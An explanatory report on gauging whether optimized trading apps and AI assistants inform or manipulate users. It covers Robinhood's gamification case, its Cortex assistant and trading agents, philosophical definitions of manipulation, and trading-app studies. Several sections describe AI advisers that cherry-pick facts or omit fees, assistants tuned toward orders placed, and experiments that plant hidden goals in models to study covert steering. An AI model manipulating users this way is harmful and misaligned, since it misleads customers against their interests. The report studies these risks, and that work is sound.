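# How to measure whether an optimized AI system manipulates or informs its users, with the evidence from gamified trading

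## Trading apps, engagement features and AI assistants

Trading apps let members of the public buy and sell shares, options and cryptocurrency on their phones. Brokers design the apps' notifications, lists and rewards to keep customers active, and some have recently added AI assistants that discuss investments and place orders. Brokers also record every trade, which makes the apps an unusually good source of evidence on whether software that a company tunes to change people's behavior informs its users or manipulates them. Manipulating users here means, roughly, getting around their reasoning.

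The best-documented dispute concerns Robinhood, an American broker that charges no commission on share trades. On December 16, 2020, enforcement staff at the Massachusetts Securities Division, which regulates brokers in the state, filed an *Administrative Complaint* accusing Robinhood of using game-like strategies "to manipulate customers into continuous interaction" with its app. They described confetti that fell down the screen after each trade and a list of the hundred stocks most popular with other Robinhood customers. People who had not yet traded might receive a notification that began "Choosing stocks is hard", with a flexed-biceps emoji and a link to the stocks whose prices had moved most. Customers waiting for a new cash management product could move up the waiting list by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day.

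The Division counted trades to show that the app's engagement features worked. At least 241 customers with no investment experience averaged five or more trades a day, and one of them made 12,748 trades in a little over six months, about 92 a day. These counts are weak evidence that features such as confetti caused the trading, because the Division did not compare these customers with similar people who used a plainer app. It also gave no figure for what they gained or lost by trading. Robinhood had 486,598 accounts in Massachusetts, and a few hundred of those customers might have traded this heavily without the features.

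Accounts differed on how often Robinhood showed customers confetti. Robinhood (2021) announced on March 31, 2021 that it was replacing the confetti with other animations, and said the old design had celebrated "firsts": a first trade, first steps with cash management, a successful referral. The company did not mention regulators, though Finextra's *Amid gamification accusations Robinhood ditches confetti* linked the change to the complaint. When the case settled, the Division also said the confetti appeared only after a customer's first trade. The frequency matters because a reward after every trade could train a habit, while a single burst at the start is much less likely to.

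Robinhood settled with the Massachusetts Securities Division in January 2024, after suing to block the proceedings and, according to the legal publisher CCH, losing in the state's highest court. Under the Division's *Consent Order*, Robinhood paid $7.5 million. The payment was not for the app's confetti alone, since it also covered platform outages, careless approval of options trading and a 2021 data breach. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the facts about its app, and a spokesperson quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024) rejected the premise that any part of it was "gamified". The Division found breaches of its rules on ethical conduct and supervision. It also wrote that it did not intend the order as a final one on "fraudulent, manipulative, or deceptive conduct", and the accusation of manipulation that was prominent in 2020 never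 received a ruling.

### Engagement features

Design features meant to engage retail investors (people trading their own money) on a digital platform are usually called digital engagement practices, or DEPs. Gamification is a narrower term. *Game Over*, a note by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, defines it as applying typical elements of game playing to other activities. A notification that a share price has fallen, for example, is a DEP but not gamification. Other platforms also use points and leaderboards. The Massachusetts case covers most of the remaining types.

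| Type of DEP | Robinhood's version | What became of it in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Celebration | Confetti | Ended March 31, 2021; permanent ban, extending to celebratory images tied to how often customers trade |
| Game of chance | Imitation scratch-off ticket revealing a free share | Ended April 5, 2021; permanent ban |
| Competition for a place | Tapping the card to climb the waiting list | Ended after the complaint; permanent ban |
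| Prompt toward a list | Notifications linking to "Top Movers" and "100 Most Popular" | Ended by January 2022; permanent ban |
| Popularity ranking | Lists of popular stocks inside the app | Still legal, with a notice that the list reflects Robinhood's own data |
| Alert | Notifications of price changes in shares the customer holds | No specific ban |

Roughly speaking, the permitted features give customers information about the market, unlike most of the banned ones. That is a sensible distinction for a regulator to make, but the Division made it by judgement. The order does not compare the effects of a popularity list and confetti, and the list could easily have a larger effect on trading because it names particular stocks to a beginner.

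### How a broker earns from activity

People are suspicious of these features because of how brokers make money. The oldest method is the commission, a fee on each trade. A broker that quotes its own prices can instead earn the spread, the gap between the price at which a customer can buy and the lower price at which the same customer could sell. Robinhood relied on payment for order flow, in which market makers (trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell) pay the broker to send them its customers' orders. The Division inferred in its complaint that more trades mean more revenue. Brokers also make money from leveraged products, which give the customer a position larger than the money put down and so magnify both gains and losses. The broker collects interest on the loan or charges on the bigger position.

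Robinhood earns most of its revenue from its users' trades. In the third quarter of 2026, transactions brought in $867 million of its $1,424 million in revenue, or 61 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). The share a year earlier was about 57 percent, calculated from Robinhood's own figures. Over that year, crypto trading volume in the app fell by 48 percent, and the company's crypto transaction revenue fell by 55 percent.

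Robinhood has an interest in what its customers trade, as well as how often. In the quarter, it earned $399 million from options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, but only $121 million from ordinary shares. Event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, brought in $173 million, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

Robinhood has reasons to keep its customers solvent. A customer who loses everything stops trading, and the company also earns interest and subscription fees, which depend on people staying and bringing more money. Broker and customer also both want the app to work. Their interests conflict over extra trades that earn the broker money but leave the customer worse off.

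### How an interaction is optimized

Suppose a broker wants to improve the notification it sends to people who have opened an account but not yet traded. Its staff write two versions, and software sends each to a few thousand of these customers at random and records, say, the share who trade within a day. If 5 percent trade after version A and 6 percent after version B, the staff keep B and test it against a new version. After fifty rounds, the wording may be very effective without anyone at the company knowing why. The test favors B whether it explained something that A left unclear or made people afraid of missing out. The Massachusetts filings describe what Robinhood put on the screen but don't establish whether the company developed it this way.

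The same loop applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. In one common form of training, the developer has the model write several replies to the same message, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of messages, this shifts the model toward whatever earns a high score. Another method, which takes less computing, changes only the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Developers write several prompts, test each on a fixed set of questions, called an evaluation set, and keep the one that scores best. If the score is the number of orders customers place after a conversation, the result may be an assistant that encourages trading without any instruction to do so.

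Robinhood's assistant, Cortex, is a working example of the prompt route. *Robinhood Cortex* (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026), an account by three of the company's engineers, describes one model with access to the app's data and a core prompt of about 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The prompt contains principles, compliance rules and 40 worked examples. For quick repairs, such as after a stock split, the engineers add "steering examples" that the system retrieves when a customer's question resembles them. They used an evaluation set to compare the old and new versions at scale before release, but they do not disclose what it scores. This matters because the same software could run an assistant tuned for correct figures or one tuned for orders placed.

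An optimized assistant is also harder to examine than an optimized notification. The Division could quote Robinhood's notifications word for word in its complaint. But Cortex generates a new answer for each customer using that customer's holdings, so an investigator has to look for a tendency across thousands of different conversations.

### Assistants and agents in late 2026

When Robinhood announced Cortex in March 2025, it planned for the assistant to summarize market news and suggest ideas but not execute trades, according to a report carried by Fidelity. By December the plan had expanded, and Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025) describes an assistant that customers could use to talk through an idea and then place the order. Robinhood released the first version in early 2026 to eligible subscribers to its paid tier. Cortex has access to a customer's positions,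 what they cost and how much money is free to spend. In an example from Robinhood's engineers, a customer asks for "covered calls" to sell, which are options that earn the customer a fee now in exchange for a promise to sell shares at a set price later. Robinhood attaches a notice that nothing Cortex produces is a recommendation.

Agents can also trade without a person pressing a button each time. In May 2026 Robinhood let customers connect AI agents from other companies to its platform. Quartz (2026) reported that at launch these agents could trade only stocks, and that account holders got a notification for every trade. On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up in the app by naming the agent, choosing a model and describing a strategy in plain English. The agent can spend only what the customer puts in a separate account, and it needs the customer's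 approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. The company presented these features as a step toward becoming "the #1 place for active traders".

Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the agents that week, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In its own announcement, Robinhood promised them "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect outside agents. Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood said only that agents use its tools that often, which presumably includes looking up prices. Customers had opened about 150,000 accounts for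 agents, so the average is about 200 uses per account per day, an unknown fraction of which are trades.

It is unsettled who is responsible for an agent's influence. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and likens taking an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. Customers accept all the risk of their agents' orders, according to Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. In the summer of 2026, US lawmakers questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, about such trading, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood's support staff can compare the instructions a customer gave with what the agent then did. For measuring influence, a log of this kind is more useful than the legal positions because, unlike a count of trades, it separates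 trades the customer asked for from those that were the agent's idea.

### Four terms for reading the evidence

Much of the evidence on these features comes from randomized experiments. Researchers choose at random who gets a feature so that, apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the feature. The version without the feature is the control condition. If researchers randomly split 2,000 new customers into two equal groups and send a notification to only one, the other group's trading shows how much people would have traded without it.

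Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If customers make an average of 10 trades a month, with a standard deviation of 20, an increase of 0.1 standard deviations is two extra trades a month.

Studies of trading-app features often report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 20 percent of the control group buy a risky stock and 30 percent of those who saw the feature do. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the control group and 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 for the second group, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. The second group is only 1.5 times as likely to buy, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of chances will overestimate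 the effect.

If an experiment of this kind showed that the "Top Movers" notification raised trading, we could conclude that the notification caused the extra trades, because its recipients were chosen at random. One newcomer might have wanted to follow prices and learned from the notification where to find them. Another might have meant to buy and hold a broad fund, but bought whatever had jumped that morning because it was on the screen. The data would include one extra trade for each of them, which wouldn't be enough to tell whether the notification had informed or manipulated them.

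## Defining manipulation so that it can be tested

An investigator cannot tell from a count of trades alone whether a notification informed or manipulated a customer. The other evidence needed depends on the definition of manipulation. Some definitions call for evidence about the customer's beliefs, and others for evidence about how the broker chose the message.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, separates which influences are manipulative from when manipulation is wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, also argues for defining manipulation before judging it, because a manipulative act can be good. For example, a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. If manipulation meant wrongful influence, researchers would have to settle the ethics of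 each case before counting it.

### Coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) compares ways a car dealership manager could get the sales team to work late. Arguing that long summer evenings bring in more buyers is persuasion, because the staff can weigh the argument. Threatening to fire anyone who goes home is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option. Unlike coerced people, who usually know exactly what is happening to them, manipulated people often do not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include manipulation, and calls the use of reasons and evidence "rational persuasion".

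Deception means intentionally causing false beliefs, and it doesn't require a false statement. In one of Sunstein's examples, a company sells a painkiller that has no proven effect by truthfully citing "dozens of satisfied customers". El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Frightening people into a choice is another kind, and it need not give them a false belief.

A nudge is a design that steers people toward a choice, usually one the designer thinks is better for them, without taking away the alternatives. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. Some nudges only make information easier to understand, while others rely on quirks of judgement. For example, patients may be more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent death rate.

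Defenders of nudging point out that every choice has to be presented somehow, just as a trading app must list its products in some order. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, concludes that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, though particular nudges may be objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the inevitability of nudging does not excuse every nudge. Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to push a job rival out of the door. Similarly, a broker has to list its products in some order, but it still needs to justify putting those with the highest fees at the top.

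### Five accounts and what each requires us to observe

A common view defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, the definition covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, since most manipulated people do think about what they are doing. If "bypasses reason" describes every influence that isn't an argument, the definition includes graphic warnings about texting while driving and dressing up for an interview.

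*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation more precisely, as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. For example, beliefs should be true, fear should be in proportion to the danger, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Noggle later broadened this into a theory, discussed in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. One such mistake is giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

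To apply Noggle's account, we would have to find out what customers believe, feel and attend to after using the app, and compare this with what they should. That is fairly easy for beliefs, since we can ask customers what a product costs and check the answer. It is harder for emotions, because someone has to decide how excited a person ought to be about buying one share. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard applies. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standard, so a broker that sincerely thought day trading was good for beginners could excite them about it without manipulating them. Others use an objective standard, which is much easier to test because we would not have to prove what the broker thought.

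Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They ask whether people are aware of the influence, or could easily become aware of it, not whether it makes them less rational. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink are tempting that person openly, so they aren't manipulating. But if they secretly arrange for a dieting friend to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, they are manipulating, even though the articles are accurate and the friend already wanted to drink less.

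This account would require us to find out how much customers know about how the app influences them. It is often unclear which part of the influence has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The driver can see the message and can guess that Uber wants more driving, but may not notice that the target is arbitrary, or that it works because people dislike stopping just short of a goal. Critics of the account also point out that nagging and guilt trips are obvious to the person subjected to them, yet most of us call them manipulative.

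Those cases are part of the reason Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless. On his account, a manipulator picks a method because it works, without regard to whether it reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", since many manipulators plan their work with great care. To apply his account, we would examine the broker's records of how it chose its messages. The account fits optimized software well, because a test designed to keep whichever wording produces the most trades ignores whether that wording reveals a reason to trade. But the account may be too broad, since it seems to count a message as manipulative even if it produced the most trades because it was clearer.

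*Defining Manipulation* (2025) summarizes Sunstein's 2025 account of manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He called it a form of trickery in an interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), but he doesn't offer this as a complete definition, and his book contains a second one. Nobody can observe respect directly, so his earlier wording in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) is more useful for measurement. It says an influence can be manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. We could check whether customers had the time and the facts to think, and whether they could explain their choice afterwards, but we would still have to decide how much is sufficient.

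The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds a condition about the target's self-interest. In her account, manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals in ways that are "typically not in [their] self-interest", or are likely not to be in the case at hand. Testing for this requires data on how customers fare as well as on how they think. The word "typically" makes the test more practical, because researchers need to show only a general tendency, not that each customer lost out.

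### Four cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on particular cases, such as four practices of a hypothetical broker. The broker shows confetti after every trade because doing so raised trading in a test. It sends customers an accurate alert that a share they own has fallen half a percent, which happens most weeks and is not useful to know. It sends a "last chance" message about an offer that has no deadline. Its AI adviser states only facts, but selects those that favor the product that pays the broker most and does not mention the payment.

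| Case | Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Hidden influence (Susser and others) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Too little deliberation (Sunstein) | Against self-interest (Barnhill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confetti after a trade | Yes, if trading comes to feel like more of an achievement than it is | Unclear: customers see the confetti but perhaps not its effect | Yes: it gives no reason to trade | Probably, if it leads to trades without thought | Only if the extra trades typically cost customers |
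| Accurate but uninformative alert | Yes, if customers pay the fall too much attention | Probably not, unless its timing targets a weakness | Yes, if the broker sends it only to raise trading | Probably not: customers can consider it or ignore it | Only if reacting typically costs customers |
| False "last chance" message | Yes: a false belief and needless urgency | Yes: customers cannot tell that the deadline is invented | Yes: the reason it gives is not real | Yes, or else a case of deception | Usually, but not if it hurries people into something good for them |
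| Adviser using selected true facts | Yes, if customers misjudge which product is better | Yes, unless customers know about the selection | Yes: the payment determined which facts to include | Probably: customers weigh a rigged set of facts | Only if the product is typically worse for customers |

Even the false deadline, which is the easy case, might not count as manipulation under Barnhill's account if the broker was offering free money that customers would otherwise have forgotten to claim.

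The accounts disagree most about the price alert, although nobody disputes its accuracy. Whether it manipulates anyone could depend on the broker's reason for sending it, how customers respond, or whether anything about it is hidden. Under most of the accounts, an investigator could not tell from the text alone whether the alert is manipulative.

The AI adviser might no longer count as manipulative if the broker told customers that it had selected the facts and why, because the influence would no longer be hidden. But many customers might still have a wrong idea of which product was cheaper, and on Noggle's account that could still be manipulation. Sunstein lists a similar case, in which a property company gets tenants to focus on the monthly rent rather than on very high costs for electricity, water and repairs.

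### Software without intentions

Several of these definitions assume that someone is trying to influence someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps those that increase purchases. Such an algorithm could easily settle on notifications that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, that software cannot manipulate because it has no intentions, or that software manipulates in a looser sense. We could also hold the software's designers responsible for not taking enough care.

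The last answer works fairly well for brokers. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. The staff of a broker that ran fifty rounds of notification tests, and never asked why the winning wording worked, would meet that description. The answer is harder to apply when nobody chose the aim. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a language model can pick up manipulative behavior by imitating its training text, which includes novels full of manipulative characters.

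Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This definition does not require the system to have a mind. To test for intent, they suggest adapting other researchers' method, which changes the consequences of a system's actions and checks whether its behavior changes in response. If urgent messages stopped producing trades, a system that was still testing its notifications would drop the urgent wording, but a fixed message would stay the same. So this test could find intent in the process that selects messages, though not in a message itself.

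### From four dimensions to later definitions

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues organized the existing definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They found problems with each of these four dimensions and did not combine them into a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's score in training. A diagram of causes can show such incentives. If an arrow runs from the assistant's message to the customer's fear of missing out, another from the fear to an order, and a third from the order to the score, then the system has an incentive to cause fear. The incentive doesn't prove that the system causes fear, because training may never have produced the tactic. A system could also act manipulatively by chance, without an incentive.

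Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues thought manipulation probably requires it, but doubted surveys could measure it well. People may be wrong about how an app works, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

Under the cited definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as better off and which alternative to use as the baseline. For a trading app, the baseline might be a plainer app, a competitor's app or no trading at all, and the same feature could look harmful compared with one but harmless compared with another.

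Later researchers kept parts of this scheme. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the draft law's ban on manipulative techniques, but warned that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation on average and sometimes backfires. El-Sayed and colleagues left out intent and defined manipulative output by its likely effect on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues still write that manipulation "deliberately" undermines reasoning, but they measure manipulative cues and changes in people.

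In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) look at how hidden the influence is, whether it uses a person's vulnerabilities, and whether it is tailored to that person. They do not require all three, and they ask separately whether the influence is wrong. In October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defined AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them, with no mention of harm.

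Akbulut and Shen and their colleagues avoid the problem of intent in their experiments by writing a hidden goal into the model's instructions. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but it does not help with a commercial assistant whose instructions and training scores are secret. Researchers now largely leave harm out of the definition and measure it separately. That seems right insofar as people can agree that a message is misleading but disagree about how much damage it did.

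### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by how someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage done by what the person then believes or does. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder.

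A definition based only on outcomes would miss failed attempts. Suppose a broker sends a false "last chance" message to 10,000 customers, of whom 9,900 ignore it and 100 buy a share that happens to go up. Judged by its results, the message did no damage and even made some customers money, but the broker misled or tried to mislead all 10,000, and the next share may go down. Akbulut and colleagues add a practical reason for looking at the process: before release, a model's behavior is what developers can reliably observe. Some laws, however, define manipulation mainly by its results.

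A definition based only on process has the opposite weakness. It can miss steering that is truthful but one-sided. Suppose fund A returned 9 percent last year before fees and charges 1.5 percent, while fund B returned 8.8 percent and charges 0.1 percent. An AI adviser correctly tells a customer that fund A had the higher return before fees, but does not mention either fund's fees. After fees, the customer would have earned about 7.5 percent from A and 8.7 percent from B. A reviewer who checked the conversation for false statements and threats would find none. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

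El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways that AI can influence people, so their definition can cover the fund adviser. Cherry-picking is hard to detect because a reviewer has to know what the adviser could have said and whether the missing fact would have mattered to the customer. Every useful answer leaves out some facts, such as the fund manager's place of birth, but fees matter to almost anyone choosing between similar funds. To show that an omission made a difference, an investigator would need to compare what customers understand or choose with and without the missing fact.

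Akbulut and colleagues measure both how often a system uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far it changes what people believe or do (efficacy). In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other. Efficacy is also only a rough guide to outcome harm, because people may change their minds for good reasons.

### A working definition

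In this report, an interaction is manipulative if it tends to change what people believe or do by exploiting a bias, misrepresenting the facts or omitting facts that matter to the choice, in a way that worsens their reasoning about the choice. This definition closely follows that of El-Sayed and colleagues but explicitly includes omitting facts. It does not require anyone to intend the effect, hide the influence or lose money.

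Exploitation is a separate finding from manipulation. An operator exploits users when it influences them to make a choice that benefits the operator but leaves them worse off by their own goals. The two often occur together, but a false deadline that hurries people into claiming free money manipulates them without exploiting them. A sales pitch for an overpriced fund could be exploitative even if it is complete and accurate.

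Under this definition, the false "last chance" message is manipulative if it tends to work on people at all, and the selective adviser is manipulative if its omissions leave customers with a worse understanding of their options. We can't classify the confetti or the price alert until someone measures how they affect customers' thinking. The evidence from Massachusetts doesn't settle the question for confetti, because the regulator counted trades and did not report how the confetti affected anyone's judgement.

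The definition has several limits. It can't distinguish a company that set out to mislead from one that was careless, so assigning blame requires other evidence. It also counts well-meant tricks as manipulation. It misses some open pressure. If a customer gives in to the tenth reminder while knowing that the trade is a bad idea, this would be manipulation under Noggle's later account, but the customer's reasoning may have been sound throughout. Someone also has to decide what counts as good reasoning, which is much less controversial for a fund's fee than for the thrill of a first trade.

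### Whether the line is too vague to measure

One could object that no definition will make manipulation measurable because the concept has no clear edge. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and lacking transparency. On his view, no set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, and cases range gradually from clear manipulation to clearly innocent influence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about their body.

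We can measure the features of manipulation without agreeing on exactly where it begins. Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, identifying the specific feature that prompted a complaint often matters more than defining manipulation. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each of two versions of an AI adviser, without knowing which version produced which, and find that the old version left out a relevant fee in 20 conversations and the new version in 110. The new version is worse in this respect, however we define manipulation. The reviewers can also judge some of the same conversations independently. If they often disagree about whether a fee was relevant, that feature needs a more precise description.

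This reply leaves two problems. If the new version omits more fees but invents fewer deadlines, someone has to decide which matters more. Reviewers may also agree on a label that has little to do with the effect on users. Shen and colleagues scored conversations between people and a language model using four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

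A ban on manipulation also has to specify which practices it covers. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) acknowledges that a legal right against manipulation could be too vague or too broad, and recommends starting with the most egregious practices. For a trading app, that would mean banning invented deadlines first and waiting for better evidence of the effects of uninformative price alerts before deciding whether to ban them.

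## Separating the effect of a feature from the kind of person who uses it

To show that a price alert or an AI adviser worsens customers' reasoning, researchers must first show that it changes what customers think or do. The easiest method is to compare users with non-users, but the result is hard to interpret. In an Institute for Family Studies survey, 64 percent of men aged 18 to 29 who trade stocks daily described themselves as failures, about the same rate as among daily gamblers. *The Metric Brokers Use to Track Engagement Also Tracks User Demoralisation* (Chepkova, 2026) reports two proposed causes, gamified apps and a wider financial pessimism among young investors. Or men who already feel like failures may take up daily trading as a way out. The survey result is consistent with all three explanations.

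A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises because different kinds of people chose to join them. Comparisons of trading apps are prone to selection effects because customers pick their own app. Someone who wants excitement is more likely to choose an app with confetti, and would probably trade more than average on a plain one too. Comparing the two apps' customers therefore mixes the effect of the app with differences between the people, so it can't show that an app changed anyone's behavior, let alone that it manipulated them.

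### Trading records from British apps

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. The researchers collected trading records from several of the apps with the most British customers, covering seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. They linked these records to credit files to estimate investors' incomes and see who had fallen behind on debts. After excluding accounts that never held more than £100 during the study, they had 176,159 investors, of whom 106,961 had a matching credit file.

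The researchers then counted the DEPs on each app, such as leaderboards, notifications and preset investment amounts. They classed apps with one or none as low, those with two to four as medium, and those with five or more as high. The median customer made 0.7 trades a month on high-DEP apps and 0.1 on low-DEP apps. That is a sevenfold difference, but the typical high-DEP customer still traded only about five times in seven months. The averages were higher, at 15 and 1 trades a month, because a minority of customers traded very heavily.

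Large losses were also more common among customers of high-DEP apps. The researchers called a loss large if a customer sold investments at a loss of more than 2 percent of their income for the period, or about £426 for someone on the median income. Ten percent of investors on high-DEP apps had a large loss, compared with 7 percent on low-DEP apps. The gap widened to 4.8 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and how long people had held their accounts.

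They also adjusted for whether each customer had used cryptocurrency or contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD pays out the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset, and customers usually trade it with leverage. The median CFD position in the study was ten times the money the customer put down. Only high-DEP apps in the sample offered either product.

| High-DEP apps compared with low-DEP apps | Adjusted for age, gender and account length | Also adjusted for CFD and crypto use |
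|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large loss | 4.8 points higher | 0.8 points higher |
| Return on investments sold, as a share of income | 1.3 points lower | No significant difference |
| Return on investments still held, as a share of income | 4.2 points lower | 1.3 points lower, not significant |

Gathergood and colleagues conclude that trading in these two products could account for virtually all of the worse performance on high-DEP apps. Crypto prices fell heavily during the study. If they had risen, the same customers using the same features might have looked like better investors than everyone else.

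The researchers do not claim that DEPs caused the losses, because the apps also differed in their products and customers. The median high-DEP customer was 34, earned £33,654 after tax and had a portfolio of £1,255 at its peak, while the median low-DEP customer was 40, earned £43,839 and had £13,348. Adjusting for age and gender doesn't remove differences in vulnerability, attitude to risk or reasons for investing, and the firms did not collect enough data on these. Financial distress was more common among customers of high-DEP apps (5.1 percent, against 1.9 percent), but the researchers could not tell whether it came before or after the investing.

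The figure of 0.8 points is not a reliable estimate of the features' true effect. A leaderboard full of CFD traders might lead 100 people to try CFDs, ten of whom suffer large losses. An analysis that adjusts for CFD use would compare these people with other CFD users and attribute most of the losses to the product, although none of the 100 would have bought it without the leaderboard. If they had instead joined the app because it sold CFDs, an analysis that ignored the product would wrongly attribute their losses to the leaderboard. Gathergood and colleagues acknowledge that DEPs may do harm by drawing people into riskier products, but they can't tell from their records how often this happened.

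Harm did not rise consistently with the number of features on the medium-DEP apps. After the first set of adjustments, large losses were 1.6 points less common on them than on low-DEP apps, perhaps because their customers had little money invested. But their customers had the worst returns on investments they still held, 12.7 points below those on low-DEP apps.

Differences in behavior were more robust than differences in returns. The researchers made an index of eight warning signs, inspired by research on problem gambling, such as trading more than once a day on average or investing while 90 days behind on a debt. On high-DEP apps, 5.6 percent of investors showed three or four of these signs, compared with 0.21 percent on low-DEP apps. Without CFD traders, the high-DEP figure fell to 1.5 percent, still about seven times the low-DEP figure. CFDs therefore do not explain the whole difference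 in behavior, but people inclined to gamble may have preferred the apps with more features.

About 10 percent of the customers were active on more than one app, so researchers could make a better comparison by looking at the same person's trading on a plain app and on a high-DEP app. Age, income and general taste for risk would then be the same on both sides. This could still mislead, because someone might keep their retirement savings on the plain app and use the other to speculate.

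Whether these apps harm their users also depends on what those people would do without them. Gathergood and colleagues point out that for some customers the alternative might be online gambling, where people lose money much faster. For those customers, an app could look harmful compared with a plain broker and still leave them better off than gambling would.

### Assigning features at random

Researchers can remove the selection effect by assigning the features at random. *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior* (Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, 2024) reports a randomized online experiment in which nearly 1,000 volunteers traded in artificial scenarios on platforms the researchers had built. One platform was plain, and another had rewards and information features like those of Robinhood and eToro. The researchers also looked at which kind of platform people preferred.

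Confetti and achievement badges raised trading volume by 5.17 percent on average. People with less financial knowledge tended to prefer the platform with these rewards. Gamification accounted for 30 percent of the difference in trading between the gamified and plain platforms, and self-selection accounted for the other 70 percent.

To see how the split works, suppose that on a plain app, people who prefer plain apps make 100 trades and people who prefer gamified apps make 112. Suppose also that gamification adds five trades for everyone.

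| | Trades on the plain app | Trades on the gamified app |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer plain apps | 100 | 105 |
| People who prefer gamified apps | 112 | 117 |

If everybody uses the app they prefer, an outsider sees only the 100 and the 117. Gamification caused five of the 17 trades in that gap, or about 30 percent. The other 12 come from differences between the people who choose each app. Assigning apps at random reveals the two missing numbers, because some people then use the app they would not have picked.

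The numbers in the example are close to the real ones. The University of Toronto's announcement, *Research shows gamified investment sites have risks for novice investors* (2024), links a preference for the gamified platform with 12.5 percent more trading. Adding the 5.17 percent effect of gamification gives a total gap of 17.67 percent, of which gamification accounts for 29 percent. The announcement also attributes just under a third of the 5 percent rise to gamification, which would make its effect about 1.5 percent. This looks like a misreading, since the researchers give 5.17 percent as the effect of gamification itself.

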